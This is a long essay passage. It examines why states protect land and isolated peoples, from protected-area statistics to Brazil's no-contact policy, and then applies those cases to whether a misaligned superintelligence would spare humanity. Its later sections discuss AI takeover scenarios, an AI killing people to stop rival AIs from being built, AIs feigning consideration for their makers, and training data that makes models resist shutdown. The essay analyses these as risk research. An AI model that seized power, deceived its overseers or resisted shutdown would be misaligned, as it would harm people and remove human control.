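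Countries sacrifice less than it seems when they protect land, because they tend to protect steep, remote places. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, divided 147 countries into one-kilometre squares and tested whether a square's height, slope, distance from roads and cities, and suitability for farming predicted whether it was in a protected area. Steeper squares were more likely to be protected in 107 countries and less likely in 25. Squares farther from roads were more likely to be protected in 108 countries and less likely in 26. Protected areas also tended to be higher up and farther from cities. They were on poorer farmland in 76 countries and on better farmland in 56, a difference that could be due to chance.

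The strictest protected areas were in even steeper and more remote places than the lenient ones. Joppa and Pfaff found no sign that national income or population explained the bias toward such land. One exception is the American wildlife refuges, which tend to be on low, fertile land because birds breed there.

Governments that protected cheap land may still have been sincere, since someone who loved nature might buy cheap land to protect more of it. But a map of protected areas is a poor measure of how much governments would give up for nature.

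### How a useless park can look successful

Remote land also makes it hard to tell whether protection works. Suppose a country has 1,000 square kilometres of unprotected forest, 800 on a plain near roads and 200 in steep mountains. Over twenty years, farmers clear 30 per cent of the forest on the plain, or 240 square kilometres, but only 5 per cent of the mountain forest, or 10 square kilometres. The government declares a separate stretch of the same mountains a park, but hires no guards and fines nobody, and farmers clear 5 per cent of the park too. Because the unprotected forest as a whole lost 25 per cent, the park appears to have reduced clearing when it made no difference.

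Farmers have cleared 250 of the 1,000 unprotected square kilometres, or 25 per cent, which is 20 percentage points more than in the park. The slope kept farmers out of the park, so the park's protection prevented no clearing. A simple comparison would wrongly attribute the whole difference to protection.

Researchers deal with this problem by matching each piece of protected land with unprotected land of similar slope, height, distance from roads and so on. In the example, they would compare the park only with unprotected mountains, and 5 per cent minus 5 per cent gives the correct effect of zero. If the government had put a well-guarded park on the plain and farmers had cleared 15 per cent of it, the simple comparison would show a benefit of only 10 points, half the figure for the useless park, while matching would show 15.

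In a worldwide sample for the year 2000, Joppa and Pfaff (2010), in *Global protected area impacts*, found natural vegetation on 94 per cent of protected land and 78 per cent of unprotected land, a gap of 16 points. When they matched protected land with similar unprotected land, the gap fell to 4 points, so about three-quarters of the apparent benefit came from the kind of land governments had chosen to protect.

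Four points is still some effect. Protection seemed to reduce the loss of natural vegetation in three-quarters of the 147 countries, and its effect was generally larger on flat land and near cities. So protection can work on land that people want, although governments protect less of that land. Matching also has limits, because researchers can only match on what they have measured, and two hills may look identical in the data even if one contains gold.

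### Whether protection keeps people out

*One-third of global protected land is under intense human pressure* (Jones, Venter and colleagues, 2018) maps human pressure across the world's protected areas. It reports intense pressure on 32.8 per cent of protected land, or 6 million square kilometres. Pressure had increased in 55 per cent of the protected areas that predate the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. The increases were smallest in large, strict protected areas.

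This is worrying, but Jones and colleagues measured conditions inside protected areas, not the effect of legal protection. Some governments draw boundaries around land that people already farm, and several categories of protected area allow villages and fields. The same caution applies to *Mixed effectiveness of global protected areas in resisting habitat loss* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which found altered habitat in 73 per cent of more than 160,000 protected areas between 2003 and 2019.

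*A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas* (Geldmann, Manica and colleagues, 2019) compared 12,315 protected areas in 152 countries with matched land outside them. It measured how human pressure changed between 1995 and 2010, using an index that combined population density, lights visible at night and cropland. On average, pressure rose at least as fast inside the protected areas as on the matched land. Protected areas did better than their matches in North America, Australasia, and Europe and northern Asia, but worse in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and tropical Asia.

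Protection may have made things worse where a government created a park, took away local people's authority to keep strangers out, and then failed to send guards. Brazil and Peru would probably have made this mistake if they had removed the Guajajara patrols or the Yine control posts. Or protection may not have been the cause, because officials may have chosen places where they already knew of coming pressure that the data missed. Geldmann and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

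Their average also hides a difference between forest and open land. When they looked separately at forests in the Brazilian Amazon, Madagascar and Sumatra, pressure had risen less inside the protected areas than on matched land. The problem was mostly farming, especially on grassland. *Identifying global hotspots of agricultural expansion into non-forest ecosystems* supports this. It estimates that farming expanded into 4 to 6 million hectares of protected grassland, wetland and other open land, and 1 to 8 million hectares of protected forest, even though much less open land is protected.

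Strict forest protection looks better in the newest studies than in the 2019 average. Negret, Rincon-Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Potential of different area-based governance mechanisms for achieving Global Biodiversity Framework goals*, compared protected areas, Indigenous lands and concessions in the Peruvian Amazon with matched land from 2005 to 2021. Strict protected areas had about 60 per cent less deforestation than expected, and more lenient ones had 49 per cent less. Indigenous lands had about a fifth less, although many of the small ones did badly. Logging concessions had 13 per cent more than expected, and mining concessions had 24 per cent more.

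Those figures suggest that Peru's decision to license logging beside the Mashco Piro's reserve matters for the forest. They probably understate the danger to the people, because a crew that fells a few valuable trees hardly shows up in satellite images but can bring influenza. Results elsewhere are less impressive. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia’s protected areas* reports that strict protection there cut forest loss by 25 per cent, though the margin of error extends almost to no effect.

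Protection also seems to need time to work. Cristiano, Pillay and colleagues (2025), in *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions*, compared where 483 mammal species lived around 1970 and in 2015. Species disappeared from places protected continuously since the 1970s at half the rate they did from matched land that was never protected. Places protected later did worse than those protected throughout. The maps are coarse, with squares of about 100 square kilometres, but the result is a good reason to care about interruptions in protection.

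Protected status has not kept miners out of forests. Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas* that mines directly destroyed about 12,865 square kilometres of forest between 2001 and 2020. About 11 per cent of this loss was inside protected areas, but the share was about 19 per cent for 2016 to 2020. South America accounted for 85 per cent of the loss inside protected areas, and Brazil had 366 mines that were still clearing protected forest. Part of the rising share may reflect the growth of protected areas, since Ren and colleagues counted losses in an area only after it became protected.

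It is still hard to tell what good management adds. In a subset of 407 protected areas, Geldmann and colleagues found no link between management scores and results, though they attributed this to the poor quality of the scores. A 2025 study of vegetation around more than 12,500 protected areas found that benefits beyond the boundary depended heavily on management, according to Down To Earth's *Protected areas expanding fast but failing to halt nature loss, studies warn*. There is much less evidence for protected areas at sea. IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026) reported that 10 per cent of the ocean was protected, but cited a 2024 finding that only 1.3 per cent was in protected areas whose management had been assessed and reported.

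### How governments take protection back

Protection can fail through encroachment, when loggers, miners, ranchers or others enter protected land. It can also fail through a protection rollback, when a government changes the law to weaken a protected area's rules, shrink the area or abolish it.

*The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues, 2019) used legal records to identify 3,749 rollbacks of protection for land and waters in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Spain, and weakened the rules on another 1.66 million. Where the cause was known, 62 per cent of rollbacks served large-scale industry, such as mining, dams, roads and commercial farming. Another 28 per cent involved local needs and claims to land.

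The raw count can mislead. Of the 269 American rollbacks, 186 came from a single 2016 rule that provisionally let tribes gather plants in national parks. Given what the United States did to the Bannock and the Blackfeet, that rule looks more like redress than a broken promise. Of all the rollbacks, 78 per cent came after 2000, but governments had far more protected land to weaken by then, and recent records are easier to find.

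The land that lost all protection equals only about 2 per cent of the land governments conserve today. This is an underestimate, because many countries' legal documents are hard to get, but most protected areas evidently survive on paper. Governments later reversed about a quarter of all rollbacks, and two-thirds of those in the Amazonian countries, but a reversal doesn't restore forest cleared in the meantime.

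Some countries have few rollbacks because their protections were limited from the start. Bolivia allows drilling and mining in certain protected areas from the day it creates them, so a new oil permit there doesn't count as a rollback. Peru's public-necessity clause for isolated peoples' reserves works similarly.

Encroachment can also lead governments to roll back protection. Golden Kroner and colleagues cite research from Brazil showing that governments were more likely to shrink or abolish protected areas that had already lost a lot of forest. Officials may regard this as updating the map, but land grabbers will learn from it that clearing protected forest can pay.

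The politics favour whoever wants the land, because they can keep trying and its defenders have to win every time. Over 30 years, Congress turned down 114 proposals to open the Arctic refuge to oil before it accepted one in 2017, according to Golden Kroner and colleagues.

### The peoples who are missing from the table

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a process only by the cases that survived it. For example, a state might encounter 100 peoples over two centuries, conquer the 90 whose land it wants, never get around to conquering the other ten, and then adopt a no-contact policy. Someone who studied only those ten would conclude that the state always leaves people alone.

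The peoples who are isolated today resemble those ten. Conquerors did not reach them, found conquest unprofitable, or killed most of them while a few families escaped into the forest. Counts of isolated peoples leave out the Panará and the Great Andamanese because outsiders reached them.

Nobody knows how many Amazonian peoples have disappeared, but there are estimates for Brazil as a whole. The Brazilian anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro compared the Indigenous peoples known there in 1900 with those still living in 1957. He listed 87 of the 230 peoples, or 38 per cent, as extinct. The number he classed as isolated fell from 105 to 33. A few of the 87 later turned out to have survivors, so that figure is somewhat too high.

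Ribeiro also started counting after four centuries of epidemics and slave raids. The linguist Aryon Rodrigues estimated that nearly 1,200 languages were spoken in 1500 in what is now Brazil, compared with about 180 at the end of the twentieth century. If each language represented roughly one people, about 1,000 peoples disappeared, or more than five for each one that remains. This is a crude extrapolation, and a people can survive the loss of its language, but even half that number would be about four times the 124 isolated groups that Survival International counts in Brazil.

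These numbers are strong evidence against the claim that powerful societies usually spare weaker ones. But they don't explain why Brazil changed course in 1987, when it had aircraft, trained contact teams and a plan to attract the last isolated groups. Survivorship bias explains why so few peoples were left for the new policy to protect, and why leaving them alone required giving up fairly little by then, but the state still had to choose that policy.

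### Which causes mattered most

Low demand for the land seems to have done the most to keep restraint in place, followed by having few intruders per enforcer, and then by principle. Courts and outside allies helped mostly by holding governments to promises they had already made, and resistance by the protected people did the least. This ranking is a judgement based on a few cases, several involving the same government, and the causes overlap.

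Yellowstone, North Sentinel and Antarctica all support the idea that low value helps protect a place, as does the worldwide tendency to put reserves on steep and remote land. The Great Andamanese also support it, since they had a harbour the British wanted and were not left alone. Ecuador's referendum and the Tanaru land count against it, and so does Peru's refusal to close forests whose timber is worth relatively little. Value can also change, as it did for krill near Antarctica, which needed little protection until companies built a business on it. New demand for minerals could similarly endanger forests that outsiders have had little reason to invade.

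The number of possible intruders matters because the enforcer has to stop all of them. Suppose 100 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of getting into a territory in a given year. The chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and one sick visitor may be enough to start an epidemic among an isolated people. FUNAI's few protection fronts face loggers and miners across much of the Amazon, while India has only one small island to patrol and still failed to stop Chau and Polyakov. Antarctica has few possible intruders of this kind, because few organisations could open a mine there. The number of intruders can't explain Block 43, Great Nicobar or the Boundary Waters, where governments themselves licensed, planned or carried out the projects.

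Principle, rather than any fall in the land's value, explains why Brazil and India stopped seeking contact. Great Nicobar and Camisea count against principle as a reliable restraint, since both governments had already promised to protect the people living there. Governments seem to act on principle when the sacrifice is small or moderate. Ecuador's referendum could still become a major exception, if the government ever closes the wells.

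Courts have a mixed record. Brazil's Supreme Court stopped FUNAI from letting land-use restrictions lapse, but court orders did not close the Jarawa road or Block 43. How a government writes a promise may matter more than who judges it. The Antarctic mining ban and American wilderness areas, which no single official can cancel, have lasted much longer than Haaland's order for the Boundary Waters. Trump cut the Bears Ears National Monument by 85 per cent by proclamation in 2017, and Biden restored it the same way in 2021.

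Outside allies did best when they needed to persuade only one powerful person, as campaigners did with Hawke over the Antarctic mining convention. In the Amazon, allies have to win repeatedly, because Indigenous patrols can turn back a logging crew, but neither the patrols nor foreign certifiers can cancel a company's concession.

The Sentinelese are the best example of resistance keeping outsiders away, and the Korubo also made their land dangerous to enter. But the Great Andamanese, the Jarawa and the Arara also fought, and they did not keep out the colony or the roads. Resistance can also bring the state closer. The Arara's attack on FUNAI's workers, for example, led the agency to send for Possuelo.

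## What the cases show about a superintelligence

Resistance did little to protect most isolated peoples, and it would probably do even less to protect humanity from a superintelligence. A misaligned AI with overwhelming power would need its own reason to leave people alone, such as a little concern for them, something to gain from them or an agreement with other AIs. AI researchers have mostly argued about whether such an AI would care about people even a little.

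### Slight kindness

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on AI risk, argued online that broad concern for other beings is part of humanity's particular inheritance and that an AI would not acquire it automatically. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted this but objected to the further suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

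Christiano's argument depends only on AI being slightly kind, meaning willing to spend a tiny share of its resources on what existing weaker beings want. Humans kill cows for beef but wouldn't do so for a trivial gain, and he thought it safe to say that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources this way. He took Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Anyone that confident must expect AI to be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only comparable minds anyone has observed.

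A millionth of world output is only about $100 million a year, out of a little over $100 trillion, and the US National Park Service alone spends billions. Much of that money pays for visitors' roads and toilets, so not all of it is spent for the sake of wildlife. Brazil's isolated peoples are a better example, because they give the state nothing in return for the land it keeps closed.

Christiano also expects an AI to have a jumble of preferences, which makes it more likely that at least one includes some kindness. Suppose an AI had 100 separate drives, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of including some concern for weaker beings. The chance that at least one did would be about 63 per cent, as with the 100 possible intruders into a territory. But if the same training shaped all the drives, they might all include the concern or all lack it, and the chance could be as low as 1 per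 cent. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

Yudkowsky explains human kindness as the result of a list of accidents. People evolved in small groups that traded favours, they use empathy to predict one another, and some took up religions that preached mercy. He thinks an AI is very unlikely to repeat this history. Christiano replied that a long list makes kindness look less rare, since other minds would have accidents of their own. Developers train AI on the writing of people who are often kind, and reward it for seeming kind. Christiano did find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution stopped shaping people while they were still fairly dim, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Enough training in situations where kindness is a handicap would therefore eventually remove that kindness.

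Christiano's claim is limited. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and thought a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it killed nobody. He also set aside AIs with strong preferences that conflict with human survival. That exclusion matters because a small kindness can coexist with a much larger harm. For example, humans spend money on animal welfare but far more on eating animals, and in the 1970s the Brazilian state paid doctors to look after the peoples whose land it was building highways across.

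### Respect for boundaries

A related proposal is that an AI trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. This would be closer to Brazil's no-contact policy than to kindness. The AI would avoid harming humans, but it would have no wish to create them if there were none, and it might not enjoy their company.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to hope that a superintelligence would let humanity survive. If people discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and could preserve it safely at trivial cost, most would not let it die out. Training on human writing might give an AI about that much regard for humanity. The essay also points out that humans treat farm animals badly because they want meat and milk, while a mature superintelligence would have no such use for people. But humanity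 would still be permanently disempowered, surviving on a small fraction of the resources it might have had, with no prospect of getting the rest.

Under the proposal, the AI wouldn't need to work out what a good human life is, but deciding where the boundary runs is difficult. India's attorney general told the Supreme Court that the Great Nicobar project involved no loss of habitation for the island's tribes, although the Shompen range over far more forest than they sleep in. By similar reasoning, an AI could take the sunlight people depend on and still claim to have left them alone, because every house on Earth would be standing.

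India's treatment of the Sentinelese is also used as a model in this debate. One forum participant noted that they are useless to India, occupy an island that others could use, and kill people who come too close, yet India respects their wish to be left alone. The participant argued that an aligned superintelligence might treat humanity in the same way. This is a fair description of Indian policy towards one island, but it leaves out the Great Andamanese and the Shompen. The argument also assumes that the AI has good values, so it gives no reason to expect the same from one that does not. Another participant doubted that leaving people to die of treatable illnesses was the most benevolent option, which is close to Hill and Walker's complaint about isolation.

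The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel hopes developers will deliberately build restraint into AI. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he recommends an AI that doubts its own judgement, moves in small steps and seeks others' agreement before it acts. He imagines one that views humans as a nature lover views wild animals and lets life take its course, even when that is painful. A reader objected that this attitude would give the AI almost unlimited licence to manage people. Yellowstone's history supports the objection, because its rangers loved wildlife but still shot wolves.

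### What sparing Earth would cost

At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area πR², so it intercepts πR² ÷ 4πd² of the light. With *R* at 6,371 kilometres and *d* at 149.6 million kilometres, that is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the Sun's energy.

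The Vale do Javari covers a little over 8 million of Brazil's 851 million hectares, or about 1 per cent. That share is some 22 million times the share of the Sun's output that the AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight.

An AI willing to give up only a trillionth of the Sun's output would still not leave Earth its sunlight, which is 4.5 parts in ten billion, or 450 trillionths. Such an AI could keep people alive, though. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone together needs around 800 gigawatts, and a trillionth of the Sun's output is roughly 380,000 gigawatts. But people would have to live in an artificial habitat, because Earth would freeze. Christiano drew a similar line. He thought that at a trillionth it mattered whether the AI merely stored people's minds, while at a billionth nobody had to die.

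Sparing Earth would take little of the Sun's light, but Yudkowsky thinks this is no reason to expect a superintelligence to do it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he compares Earth's sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but his wealth doesn't mean he will. He would have to want to, and there are far more things costing $77 than he could ever buy. Yudkowsky was answering people who claimed that a superintelligence would spare Earth simply because the solar system is large, and he is clearly right that this doesn't follow.

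The cases support him on this point. Peru could probably afford to buy out the loggers beside the Mashco Piro's reserve, but it hasn't. Even where states gave up little by holding back, as India did on North Sentinel, somebody in government had to care. But a weak motive is enough when a state or an AI gives up little by holding back, and Christiano's argument is a reason to expect a weak motive. The two arguments complement each other, and the remaining dispute is about whether the motive would exist.

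An AI might also be content with less than all the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that if such an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would regard it as a failure and build another. He also argues that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it tenacious, and that an AI with many odd goals would probably have at least one that it could always advance a little further with more energy.

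The sunlight calculation also leaves out timing. An AI that had spread through the solar system would lose little by sparing Earth, but its first factories, mines and power stations would all be on Earth. At that stage, Earth would be more like Port Blair, with its useful harbour, than like North Sentinel. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion. If each held only a billion stars, a trillionth of those stars would be four million, ample for humanity if people survived the early years.

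### Remaking what it preserves

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly expect an AI to have strange desires, none of them like a conservationist's. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that a humanlike wish to preserve nature might not save people either. Humans campaign for pandas but let the giant earwig die out. Many would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria and, given the technology, might alter the flies whose larvae eat living animals so that the victims felt less pain. An AI with a similar drive might keep humans but alter them to remove loneliness or music.

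Soares had put a related objection to Christiano, doubting that humans are kind in the relevant sense. He guessed that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. There are also many ways to satisfy a weaker being's preferences, and most could go badly. An AI that granted every wish might ruin people who wished carelessly, and it isn't obvious what it should do for a baby, who has no considered wishes yet.

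Brazil's Indian Protection Service behaved much as Soares predicts. Rondon's men would rather die than kill the people they met, but they also meant to turn them into Brazilians. For most of the twentieth century, the kindest policy available was to change them. American park managers were equally selective, and their idea of nature excluded the Tukudika.

Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes asking. If the creatures plainly hate the proposed help, most people will try something else, and they usually give some weight to autonomy. He thought only a rather unusual helper would end up doing something its beneficiaries considered as bad as murder. India's officials eventually acted as he would expect, ending the visits after the Sentinelese threatened them and turned their backs.

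But in the other cases people were asked late, and sometimes only as a formality. Brazil took 77 years to go from founding the Indian Protection Service to giving up attraction. On Great Nicobar, the government relied on a signature that the tribal chairperson says he gave without knowing what he was signing. A superintelligence would know every human language, so humanity could at least make itself understood more easily than the Awá can, and an AI that ignored human objections would do so knowingly.

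Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suspected that concern for existing beings would not survive long reflection. Modern people don't feel cruel for neglecting the harvest gods, because they no longer think in those terms, and an AI might come to regard the wishes of present-day humans in the same way. Christiano doubted that people would drop nearly all of their kindness if they had longer to think. The examples of Possuelo and Pandit support him slightly, since both men thought about contact for decades and came to respect isolated peoples' wishes more. But they had also seen people suffer when those wishes were ignored, so they had more to go on than reflection.

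Soares said the exchange had made him think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans around and warp them in some direction it preferred. He gave this a chance of at least one in a thousand.

### The danger of a second AI

An AI might also kill people without disliking them or needing their atoms. Soares argues that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone well enough to stop them from building a rival.

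No isolated people poses a danger like this. The Sentinelese can kill a trespasser, but they can't build a navy like India's. Yet states reacted strongly to much smaller threats, such as the Arara's attack on FUNAI's workers and the killing of two tourists in Yellowstone. In both cases the state wanted control and accepted that getting it would harm the weaker side.

An AI could probably take control without killing everyone. Building advanced AI takes specialised chips from a few factories, and a superintelligence could destroy the factories and take over the data centres. Some of Soares's critics add that it would be far better at building AIs than humans are, so it would have more to fear from its own successors. Humans would still be one more source of risk. But disarming people would take little more effort than killing them, so even slight kindness might be enough for an AI to spare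 them. The survivors would live under a permanent ban on the technology that might have let them challenge it.

### Competition and trade

Slight kindness might also disappear if many AIs competed. Some would care a little about humans and others not at all. If the AIs that seized the most resources also built the most successors, later AIs would increasingly resemble the ones that left nothing for humans.

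How quickly this happened would depend on how much a kind AI gave up. Suppose two AIs reinvest everything they earn, except that one gives up 4.5 parts in ten billion in each round so that Earth can have its sunlight. The kind AI would take about 1.5 billion rounds to fall to half its rival's size, so selection against it would hardly matter. But while most industry was still on Earth, sparing the planet could conceivably mean giving up a tenth of everything in each round. The kind AI would then fall to half its rival's size in seven rounds, which again makes the early period the dangerous one.

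Patient AIs could escape some of this pressure by growing as fast as their rivals and being generous later, provided people were still alive. They might also agree not to destroy what the others valued most. The states with claims in Antarctica reached a similar agreement while they were rivals, helped by inspections and the poor prospects for mining. The krill fleets had a profitable catch and a rule that needed renewal, and as soon as the rule lapsed they went back to racing for the same feeding grounds.

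Self-interest could protect people too. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes an AI that is misaligned, greedy and far stronger than humans, and asks when it would still hold back. If several AIs competed for what humans produce, people could flee from the greediest. An AI with no rivals would resemble a dictator who expects to rule for a long time and avoids ruining his subjects so that he can keep taxing them. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity might have to pay people in advance, since they could refuse to produce anything worth stealing. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that humans can neither punish nor escape.

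The model depends on humans producing something the AI can't get more easily without them, and Yudkowsky argues that they might not. Trade can benefit two countries even when one is better at everything, but the stronger side may gain more by taking the weaker side's land. His example is Europeans in the Americas, who could gain from trading with the inhabitants, but not necessarily more than the land was worth. Horses, too, were valuable for their work until people had cars.

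The history of the Amazon gives little support to Thompson's optimism. Rubber barons who wanted Indigenous people's labour enslaved them and worked many to death. The peoples Brazil now leaves alone produce nothing it wants. A long-lived AI might plan better than a rubber baron whose boom could end at any time, but being useful has done little to protect peoples who could not leave.

### Where the comparison breaks down

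Christiano measures humanity's kindness as a share of its total resources. An isolated people needs more than a share of resources, because one sick logger can infect them even if 200 million other Brazilians stay away. In most of the Amazonian cases, officials promised to stay away and other people broke in. A single dominant AI would remove this problem, because if it decided to leave people alone, no one else could get past it. But it would also hold the powers of FUNAI, Congress and the logging company, and if it changed its mind, there would be no Guajajara patrol or Supreme Court to oppose it. With many powerful AIs, humanity would be in the position of the Awá, dependent on all of them holding back or on some of them restraining the rest.

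Most of the harm in the cases was a side effect. FUNAI's teams didn't want to infect the Panará, and the men who built the BR-163 wanted a road. Soares and Yudkowsky have long argued that an AI could kill people this way, for example by blocking the Sun to collect its energy. It is encouraging that a superintelligence would know far more about the consequences of its actions than Possuelo did when the Arara began coughing. But ignorance explains only part of what happened in Brazil. Officials knew by 1912 that peaceful contact could kill most of a people, and they continued it for another 75 years because they wanted the results.

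Isolated peoples also had a connection to their protectors that humanity might not have to an AI. Possuelo, as a fellow human, could understand what it meant for a mother to die or a child to starve. Apib could sue under a constitution that covers both the Awá and the judges, and Brazilian voters and newspapers could embarrass a president. An AI that became more powerful than its makers would not be human and would not have to obey their courts. The parks are a better test of kindness across species, but they offer a weaker precedent. Congress protected Yellowstone partly for tourists, and bison are safe only where ranchers don't object to them.

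AI has one link with people that bison lack, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including the writing of Possuelo's admirers. That is the strongest reason to think the boundary-respecting proposal could work, although human writing also contains the arguments for the highways.

Restraint usually came after great losses. Brazil adopted its policy when most of the peoples it might have protected were already gone, and the deaths persuaded the sertanistas. An AI could in principle learn from Brazil's history without repeating it. But if it had to learn from its own mistakes, humanity could not benefit as the remaining isolated peoples did. They survived because the state met the Panará and others first, whereas there is no other humanity for an AI to meet before ours.

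### What experiments on language models can show

Researchers can at least test how today's AI treats weaker parties. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have looked at animals, powerless people in money games and attempts to seize power. They provide only indirect evidence about whether an AI would leave a weaker society alone.

The most useful study measures how models behave. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models booking tools and asked them to arrange trips for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. In Seville, for instance, a model could choose a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, or five harmless outings such as a flamenco show. Across 13 scenarios, random booking would have avoided harm to animals 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 per cent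 of the time, and two others only 19 per cent.

Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made the harmful option the best match for the customer's request, so a model that tried only to please the customer would score badly. The results therefore don't show that the models preferred cruelty. But much of the harm in the Amazon was also a by-product of people doing a job well. When the instructions described the travel company as one that cared about people, animals and places, the share of harmless choices rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models could evidently take animals into account, and mostly did so when told that their employer cared about them.

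The scores also varied with the activity. Models avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent. They tended to do better where the animals' welfare got more attention in news, web searches and Wikipedia, although 13 scenarios are few for such a comparison. If the models are picking up public concern from their training text, this gives some support to the idea that AI can inherit regard for weaker beings. But it would also inherit the gaps in that concern, and might have very little regard for a people that nobody writes about.

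Asking models for moral judgements gives similar results. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) showed them remarks such as praise for a durable pair of buffalo-hide boots. The models were good at recognising prejudice against animals but rarely called it wrong.

Models seem more protective of human societies than of individuals. In *PowerBench* (2026), they refused to help with power grabs much more often when the target was a society. They were also warier of AI agents than of people. When their answer to a power-shifting request depended on which of the two was asking, they favoured the person 71 to 76 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but the models were judging others' attempts to gain power, and being strict with others doesn't guarantee restraint when one's own interests are involved. Peru's ombudsman got the loggers out of the Nahua's reserve, while the state kept its gas block there.

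The dictator game comes closer to measuring slight kindness. One player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split, so neither fear nor hope of return can explain a gift. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) gives language models the dictator's part, and varies the instructions because small changes in wording can significantly alter a model's decisions. Another problem is that a chatbot has no use for the money. It loses nothing by giving half away, whereas Ecuador's voters were giving up about $1.2 billion a year.

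An AI's preference for doing nothing could look like respect. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models showed more omission bias than humans, judging harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. An AI with this bias might hesitate to dismantle a society, but it might also let an epidemic run when it could have sent a cure. The experiment used only 13 pairs of scenarios, so the bias needs better evidence.

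A model that behaves well in every test may still change with later training. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. They found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resistance to being shut down. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data predicted its effect correctly in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If about 150 harmless-looking examples can make a model resist shutdown, later training could presumably remove a small regard for the weak without anyone noticing.

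An AI's consideration for people could also be a pretence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that developers train AIs to seem human, and that an AI may have its own reasons to appear more humanlike than it is. A model that depends on its makers has a strong incentive to be considerate towards them. India's restraint towards North Sentinel is informative because India could have landed there at any time in the past thirty years. No language model has yet had that kind of power over people, so considerate behaviour from one is less informative.

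A better experiment would give an AI agent a reason to displace others. Researchers could assign the agent a long task in a simulated economy, put a weaker group on land it needs, and raise the value of the land until the agent takes it. They could repeat the test with rival agents, without supervision, and with a group that can't complain. The results would still be about today's models, but they would at least show how much a model gives up before it stops leaving others alone.
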